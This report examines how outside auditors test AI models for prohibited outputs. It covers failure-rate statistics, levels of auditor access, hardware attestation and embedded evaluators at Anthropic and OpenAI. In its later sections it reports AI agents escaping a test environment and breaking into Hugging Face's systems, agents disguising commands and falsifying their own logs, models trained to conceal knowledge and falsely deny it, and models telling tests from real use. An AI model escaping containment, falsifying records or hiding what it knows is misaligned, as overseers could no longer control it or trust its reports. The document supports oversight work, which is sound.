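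The number of tests needed also depends on whether the tester wants to generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have a larger margin of error because another tester would have picked different questions. A charity needs less evidence to claim that an app fails on the ten photographs in its annex than to claim that the app fails on photographs in general. For the broader claim, ten tests on each of 20 consenting people would be more informative than 200 tests on one.

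### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When an AI grader does the counting, its errors distort the estimated failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of prohibited outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of permitted outputs that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

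Suppose a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity flags 150 of 10,000 outputs, or 1.5 percent. The formula gives a true rate of 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56 percent, which is about 56 prohibited outputs. The grader caught roughly 51 of them, and the other 99 flags were false alarms. If the grader had flagged only 100 outputs, the corrected rate would be zero, because a grader this accurate would flag about 100 outputs even if all 10,000 were permitted.

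False alarms matter most when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. When the true rate is 0.1 percent and a grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted items, about half of its flags will be wrong.

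The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the grader's error rates are accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these rates on outputs that people have labelled, and including the uncertainty of the estimates in the final interval. This uncertainty can be large. If the grader wrongly flags 2 of 200 permitted outputs, its false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. In the example above, the corrected failure rate could then be from zero to about 1.6 percent, even before allowing for chance in the sample of outputs.

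No correction will help if the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the grader is close to guessing, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. Several of the ready-made guard models that Sadhu and colleagues tested were close to guessing when they had to apply a written rule.

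Missed violations can also make a clean record look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns in customer transactions, and concluded that a flagged rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true rate. The rule of three can account for this. If a grader catches only 20 percent of prohibited outputs, 3,000 tests without a flag give an upper bound of 0.5 percent on the true rate, instead of 0.1 percent.

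The simplest way to remove most of the false alarms is for people to read all 150 flagged outputs. Finding the prohibited outputs that were missed takes longer. If people read 1,000 of the 9,850 unflagged outputs and find none that are prohibited, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. That would be about 30 prohibited outputs among the 9,850.

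### Random samples and worst-case searches

A clean test supports a claim only about requests similar to the ones in the test. Halden could send 3,000 requests in English and never discover that its filter fails in Portuguese. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles that use.

A random sample of real use avoids this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI adapted this idea for models it had not yet launched. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. It then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after launch, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

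When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly 54 percent of the time on the same categories. Overall, the simulation predicted exact rates no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, and its worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The sample also excluded conversations with attached files, so it would have missed a user who uploads a photograph and asks the model to undress the person in it.

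Outsiders can instead use conversations that people have agreed to make public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates for recent OpenAI models. They were far less accurate for behaviour involving agents and tools, which hardly appear in the older conversations.

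Randomly sampling conversations is a poor way to test a safeguard, since few ordinary users try to defeat it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A determined person might still find that failure in an afternoon. Testers therefore need to search for the worst case, changing their approach after each refusal. The share of attempts that succeed in such a search does not measure how often ordinary users encounter the failure.

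A failed search is also easy to overrate. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. How much a failure shows depends on how well the expert's results distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones. If a team normally defeats 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. If it instead defeats 85 percent of strong systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely. The team can measure its success against weak systems by attacking a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a check.

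Under an output rule, a random sample of real outputs is the better measure of how often a company broke the rule. The share of prohibited outputs in the sample gives an estimate of the total number of breaches, which can affect damages or penalties. Researchers used this method to estimate how many sexualised images Grok made. Someone who needs to prove only one breach can search for one instead.

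A worst-case search suits most safeguard rules better than a random sample, because it shows what the safeguards can withstand. Under the EU ban, the search should use only foreseeable methods, such as rewording a request. An authority applying the Digital Services Act would also want a random sample to judge the scale of the risk.

Both methods can fail if the model behaves differently under test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. This ability gives an authority a reason to prefer tests that look like ordinary use, although it doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

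### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on these questions is recent and incomplete. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain and the EU. It recommends that outside evaluators run each test item several times, check AI graders against human judgments, and report confidence intervals. It also suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But it excludes the testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, which an official would most need when judging a finding. The American draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is voluntary.

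Kaur proposes a reporting form that would fill some of this gap. It covers the unit of testing, the number of tests and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and the tester's success rate against a model with a known weakness. Developers already have most of these figures. But in a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

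## How much access to the model does an auditor need?

The charity in the Halden example needed only an ordinary account to show that the app could make a fake nude. It could not use that account to find out which filter had failed or how many other users had discovered the same wording. Halden could answer both questions, mostly from its logs and documents rather than from the model itself.

### What each kind of access shows

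*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Black-box access may include a version of the model with the filters switched off. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents.

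| What the auditor gets | What it can show about a prohibited release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the product makes the release, and how often it does so on the tested requests | What other users receive, and which safeguard failed |
| A version without filters | Whether the model would make the release if the filters failed | Whether users can get past the filters |
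| Output probabilities | How likely a particular output is, even if it is too rare to turn up in a test | How often users ask for it |
| Filter decisions | Which safeguard stopped or missed a request | Whether the filter works on requests nobody tested |
| Activations and weights | Signs that the model holds material it refuses to give out | Whether anyone could get that material through the product |
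| Training data | Whether a song or a home address was there to be memorised | Whether the model can reproduce it |
| Usage logs | What the product gave to real users, and when | What it would do with requests nobody has made |

Output probabilities can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a songwriter claims that a model can recite a 50-word verse. The auditor feeds the verse to the model and reads the probability of each word, given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the whole verse has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, so the model would print it roughly once in 200 attempts. An auditor with only black-box access would need several hundred attempts to estimate the same figure.

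Deeper access doesn't always produce more relevant evidence. Retraining a copy of a model on harmful examples can bring out abilities that the public version never shows. Charnock and colleagues value this because it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. However, a developer breaches the EU nudification ban only if users can get the image without significant technical modification, so a result from a retrained copy would not prove a breach. It might still show that the developer had relied entirely on an outer filter, which bears on whether the safeguards were adequate.

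Auditors also need time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They think a few weeks or less is enough to find obvious weaknesses, but usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with far greater capabilities than its predecessor may call for white-box access.

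### Three audits with different amounts of access

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of deeper access to a model with the value of more queries or more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out each of three audits. They then varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size. They ran each combination 64 times.

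The probes used the model's final answer, then its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the calculation. The table gives error for the first audit, where lower is better, and a score for the other two, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Gap between two groups | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for the two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
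| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 replies for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Gain from access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each |
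| Gain from queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Useful up to about 100 | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from computing power | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest probes | At most 0.035 with 3,000 replies |

The level of access mattered little for measuring the gap between groups because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor needs only those outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

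Manipulation is different because the developer chooses which output the auditor sees. A lender whose model rejects an applicant might try to look fair by sending the auditor the model's genuine approval of someone else. "Approved" is a normal answer, and a probe given only such answers scored 0.50 however many it received. The hidden layers still carry traces of the other applicant's details, which don't match the application the auditor submitted. Adding the layer closest to the input raised the score by 0.05, even when the probe already had all the later layers.

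The result also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the substituted input had to produce about the same level of confidence as the real one. When Goyal and colleagues dropped this condition and took the most similar input with the opposite answer, the model's raw score was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly, because those inputs were borderline cases and could be recognized by their scores.

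In detecting lies, more queries did not, on average, fully make up for less access to the model. A probe given 3,000 replies but no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given 100 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 replies and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. But the scores varied widely by model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of one model could require the wrong level of access for another.

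None of these audits looked for prohibited releases, so their results apply only partly here. The rate at which a product makes prohibited releases is also an average over outputs, which suggests that the number of queries matters most. This holds less well for very rare failures, for which Angell and colleagues used white-box access to avoid drawing huge samples. The manipulation result is a reason to worry that a developer might route an auditor's requests to a better-guarded model. However, the classifiers in that experiment took only five numbers as input, and a chatbot might behave quite differently.

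The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a question about hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking, and some models falsely denied knowing. The probes scored 0.56 on Llama, 0.68 on Mistral and 0.87 on Qwen, but when the test included only true and false denials, all three scores were between 0.62 and 0.69. Qwen's higher score probably came largely from recognising denials, which is much easier than telling which denials are false.

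A false denial of this kind releases nothing prohibited and may be a safeguard working as intended. But an auditor who believes it will conclude that the model has no dangerous knowledge to protect.

### Models that hide what they know

An auditor may not know which subject a model is hiding. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether black-box access is enough in that situation. They made three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters conceal their knowledge of one topic, such as athletes or wars, by giving some extra training and others hidden instructions. They then asked concealing and honest models for short stories on unrelated subjects and trained a classifier to tell the two groups' stories apart. In the realistic version of the test, the classifier was not trained on the audited model or the hidden topic.

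The classifier detected trained-in concealment more than 95 percent of the time. The extra training had made the models' stories more repetitive and less fluent. Hidden instructions did not have this effect, and the classifier failed to detect them in most cases. Ten computer science graduate students did somewhat better than chance, with 64 percent accuracy on hidden instructions and 70 percent on trained-in concealment, but they often disagreed about individual stories.

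The classifier could not detect hidden instructions in larger models (Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5) any better than by guessing, even after training on stories from the model under audit. Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors should get the model's weights so they can run it without any hidden instructions, but the study didn't test this remedy. It also avoided dangerous topics, because safety training might already have changed the models' behaviour on them.

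Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box tools. They trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, a coded instruction or the user's gender, while denying that they had one. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

When the auditor relied on direct questions, the best black-box tools raised its success rate above 90 percent for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but nothing worked well for the secret word. White-box tools helped less than the best black-box ones, apparently because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little to find in the activations. White-box tools were more useful in ordinary conversation, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

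These secrets were simple, and each came from a single round of training. The study also shows that an experiment can easily overstate how well white-box tools work. In an earlier draft, the training data for two of the models contained no unrelated conversations, which made the tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word. More varied data removed most of that advantage.

The best black-box tools in this study needed more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window gives, so an auditor can gain a lot from a more flexible interface without seeing the model's internals. Reading the internals may still help when the auditor also has other material, such as the training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

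### Is it the model that the public uses?

Test results have limited value if the public gets a different version of the model. Developers often change a model between outside testing and launch, and Charnock and colleagues warn that longer testing periods make this more likely. Auditors can easily check for changes by repeating some of the tests through ordinary accounts after launch. If the public version gives forbidden answers that the test version refused to give, the auditor knows that something has changed but doesn't know what.

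Many people also use models through hosting companies, which can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The substitute may have weaker safeguards. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this using only the returned text. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely each reply would be from that model. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to make all the replies more or less likely together, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the replies that still look very unlikely.

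The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 services that appeared to be honest. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a host that replaced one reply in ten, using 200 requests. It failed completely in one case, even with 400 requests, when the host substituted the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

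An audit of this kind costs less than 16 cents in fees, but the auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, which rules out most leading commercial models unless the developer cooperates. The test also allows hosts to use their own standing instructions, so a host could run the right model, leave out the instructions to refuse certain requests, and still pass. To check for prohibited releases, the auditor has to test the whole product, including its filters and instructions.

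A dishonest provider can also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that secure hardware is the most robust option and that no software method is reliable against a determined provider, which could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead uses cryptographic proofs, which let a provider show that it ran the computation honestly while keeping the model's parameters confidential.

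### Evidence signed by the hardware

Secure hardware isolates a program so that even the owner of the computer can't read or alter it while it runs. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded, a process called attestation, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the AI Act requires member states to set up. The prototype runs AI agents on secure Intel processors and Nvidia chips. For each user request, a planning model lists the actions the agent should need. A monitor checks each action against the list before it happens and blocks any that isn't on it. If an action would disclose personal data, an AI judge also decides whether the disclosure complies with European data protection law or American health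 privacy law.

KNOX records each action and verdict in a chain of hashes, which the hardware signs. A regulator can later confirm that nobody removed or reordered the entries. The record also includes a hash of the model's weights, so the regulator can check, without seeing the weights, that the claimed model was running.

Duddu and colleagues tested the AI judge on 150 simulated disclosures, half of them unlawful. It blocked every unlawful disclosure attempted by agents built on Llama and Ministral, but only 81.8 percent of those attempted by an agent built on Gemma. It allowed 90 to 96 percent of the lawful ones, depending on the agent. The checks that only compared an action with the list made no mistakes. Together, the judge and the checks added less than 1 percent to the running time. Using secure hardware adds a separate overhead, which was below 7 percent in earlier benchmarks.

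The signature proves which judge ran and what it decided, but the decision may still be wrong. Nearly a fifth of the Gemma agent's unlawful disclosures would have come with a genuine, tamper-proof record that they had passed the judge's check. Regulators would need to test the judge separately, much as they would any other AI grader.

The prototype has other gaps. It covers only models with public weights, and the agents used simulated versions of services such as Gmail. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, and they acknowledge that the timing of a computation can leak information. They suggest that KNOX could also check a chatbot's answers, as an audit for prohibited releases would require, but they did not evaluate this. Even then, the signed record would cover only the machine in the sandbox. To show that the public gets the same model with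 the same filters, the developer would also have to run its public service on attested hardware.

### Why developers refuse, and what auditors reply

Developers often refuse deeper access to protect trade secrets, which such access can expose. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

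Auditors can run their analyses through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices, so that the weights never leave the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues also recommend confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a log of everything the auditor does, all of which other industries already use. Auditors may not need the developer's secrets anyway. To judge whether a filter was adequate, an auditor needs its threshold and error rates far more than the design of the model behind it.

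Limiting auditors to black-box access does not keep a developer's secrets safe. Any paying customer has the same access, and Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold usage logs, which may contain users' medical questions or intimate photographs. The auditor often doesn't need to read them. The developer could run the auditor's grader on the logs inside its own systems, report the totals and hand over a small redacted sample. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had included all the logs, unless attested hardware could prove it.

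Security is the most serious concern when the material is dangerous. A list of prompts that defeat a filter would help an attacker if it leaked, and a malicious tester could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest screening the auditors, restricting the most sensitive reports to those with strong security, and redacting details that the results don't depend on. They expect this to be enough, mainly because such measures work in other industries, but admit that developers may lack the staff to run them. Some of the technical tools are also immature. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

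Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer that won't open its model could offer auditors more queries instead. This trade makes sense for estimating how often a product fails, but it would have been useless in their manipulation experiment, where a probe given only the answers never did better than chance. They therefore recommend that auditing rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

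The European Commission can order a developer to give access, but most auditors have to accept what the company offers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

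## What do outside auditors add to a developer's own testing?

Outside auditors are valuable mainly because they have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and because they may try things the developer didn't think of. They start later and see less than the developer, which can test its model at every stage of training and look at what real users receive after launch.

### What developers test, and what only they can see

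Before a launch, developers usually combine automated tests with manual ones, in which people try to get forbidden material out of the model. The tests of Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models from Swiss public research institutions, are unusually well documented. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists nine subjects that the team tested manually before releasing the models, including weapons of mass destruction, sexual abuse (including of children), hacking, harmful health advice and defamation of private people. The team also ran automated safety tests and checked whether the models refused harmless requests.

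Developers can test versions of a model that most companies don't release, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and versions without safeguards. Checkpoints show when a behaviour first appeared. The Apertus team published its base models, which have not had the later training that shapes their answers, along with a checkpoint from each later stage. An auditor who gets bomb-making instructions from the finished model can therefore find out which stage introduced the problem or failed to remove it.

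The team also published Apertus's training data, so a songwriter who suspects that the model memorised a song can search the data for the lyrics. With most commercial models, only the developer could do this.

Apertus is open, so anyone can run it on their own computer, and its developers don't see most of the conversations people have with it after launch. A company that runs its own chatbot can search its logs for a failure and repair the model for every user at once. The Apertus team requires people to accept a usage policy before downloading the models and can send them updates, but it can't make anyone install the updates.

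### Three ways to divide the work

Auditors can repeat the developer's tests, check its claims against its records, or design tests of their own.

| The auditor's task | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the developer's tests | Mistakes, selective reporting, results that hold only for a version the public doesn't get | Anything the tests were not designed to find |
| Check claims and records | Claims that go beyond the evidence, known failures that the developer left out | Failures that nobody recorded |
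| Run new tests | Weaknesses that the developer overlooked | Problems that need more time or access than the auditor has |

Repeating a test takes fairly little work if the developer shares its prompts and grading instructions. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that training may just teach models to do well on the tests that companies report. A model trained to refuse the 520 requests in AdvBench will also refuse them for an auditor, so the auditor's result adds almost nothing to the developer's.

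Auditors who check a developer's records can find problems that testing the model would not reveal. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests.

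In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private one.

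Neither review concerned prohibited releases, but auditors could easily use the same method for them. If Halden, the invented image company, announces that its filter stops nearly every attempt to undress someone in an image, an auditor can compare that claim with the filter's logs and with user complaints.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes building outside assessments around specific safety claims that an auditor can verify or falsify. Cotra objects that companies rarely make claims precise enough for this. She is concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. It is easier to make precise claims about prohibited releases. An auditor can check a claim that a filter blocked 99 percent of 5,000 listed requests, although "our safeguards are adequate" is nearly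 as vague as the claims Cotra criticises.

The records an auditor reviews can also be wrong. In the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's agents had learned to disguise commands in the logs of their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who relies on logs written by an AI agent may need a separate record produced by the machine the agent ran on.

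New tests are the best way to find what the developer overlooked, if the auditor has time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It used six test environments to look for deception and sabotage. In a later essay, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This limitation matters less for most prohibited releases, since the public uses the final version. Auditors can still use earlier versions to show whether and when the developer knew about a weakness.

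Auditors don't always need a developer's permission to assess a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of individual models. METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess their models, but it assessed models with public weights from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement.

### The European code and government laboratories

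The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers only the most powerful general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Signatories must test these models themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. After launch, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including to a version with few safeguards.

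The main risks the Code names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The outside evaluations should therefore cover instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not fake nudes, song lyrics or home addresses. An authority can't assume that anyone outside the company has tested the model for the last three.

Government testing institutes focus on many of the same dangers. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had tested its safeguards against biological misuse. The company gave the institute prototypes with some protections removed and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and some led to fixes.

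Few private auditors would get this much help, and fewer still could consult government experts with classified knowledge of weapons. A company may also be more open with a laboratory that can't fine it. But if the company refuses access or doesn't fix a weakness, the laboratory can do little more than warn ministers or publish its results.

Some private auditors also advise governments. According to its website, METR works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. This may help regulators that are short of expertise, but it also means a small group of specialists advises the authorities while depending on companies for access.

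### What auditors agreed to in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside auditors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace.

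A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these arrangements with the earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

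| Engagement | Scope | What the company can remove | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six people with employee-like access | Non-public information | Anthropic has no veto; METR can disclose that it made redactions and whether they affected important evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models work covertly against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
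| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Confidential information | Publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
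| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | Confidential information | Publishes lessons over time, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Three people for six days; seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | Any non-public information | Could describe the scope and terms; at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

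These engagements mostly examine whether models act against their developers' intentions, though Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose field is closer to the problem of models giving out dangerous instructions. Still, the terms of these engagements show what companies have been willing to concede, and an auditor checking for prohibited releases would probably have to negotiate over the same points.

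Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the redacted evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

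A few weeks earlier, METR had worked under terms that look much worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, so they had far less to reveal. The right to describe redactions is more important when an auditor has deeper access, because the auditor will learn more that the company wants to keep secret.

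An audit of prohibited releases may put fewer trade secrets at risk than other audits do, because a competitor would learn little about how to build a model from the number of fake nudes an app produced.

The rule on information from employees could be a bigger obstacle. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an engineer mentioned that the company had known about a faulty filter for months, and the company wouldn't confirm it, the auditor would need a document or a log to back this up, or would have to leave an obvious gap in the report.

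Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them.

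The Hugging Face inquiry shows that auditors can gain more access as they work. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the researchers questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts. The researchers then had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so the researchers couldn't judge whether the company had responded well.

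### How independent are these auditors?

The most familiar worry about auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. METR and Transluce refuse payment, but both accept computing resources. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face inquiry. The researchers could not keep the credits as income, but few nonprofits could easily replace that much computing.

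Companies still choose their auditors. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on its premises, checking them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable when visitors will see trade secrets, but they could also let a company keep out someone it finds difficult. Mowshowitz has doubts about Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

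Access may put more pressure on outside auditors than money does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes its disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

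METR acknowledges in the Hugging Face report that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would differ if its author were less dependent on companies.

METR does publish criticism. It wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. An auditor only protecting its access would probably have left this out. But in both reviews METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither review shows what would happen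 if METR concluded that a company should withdraw a profitable model.

An auditor can reduce its dependence on any one company by assessing several together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one of them had withdrawn, its absence would have been conspicuous. Companies can still decline to join the next assessment, so a legal duty to admit auditors would offer firmer protection.

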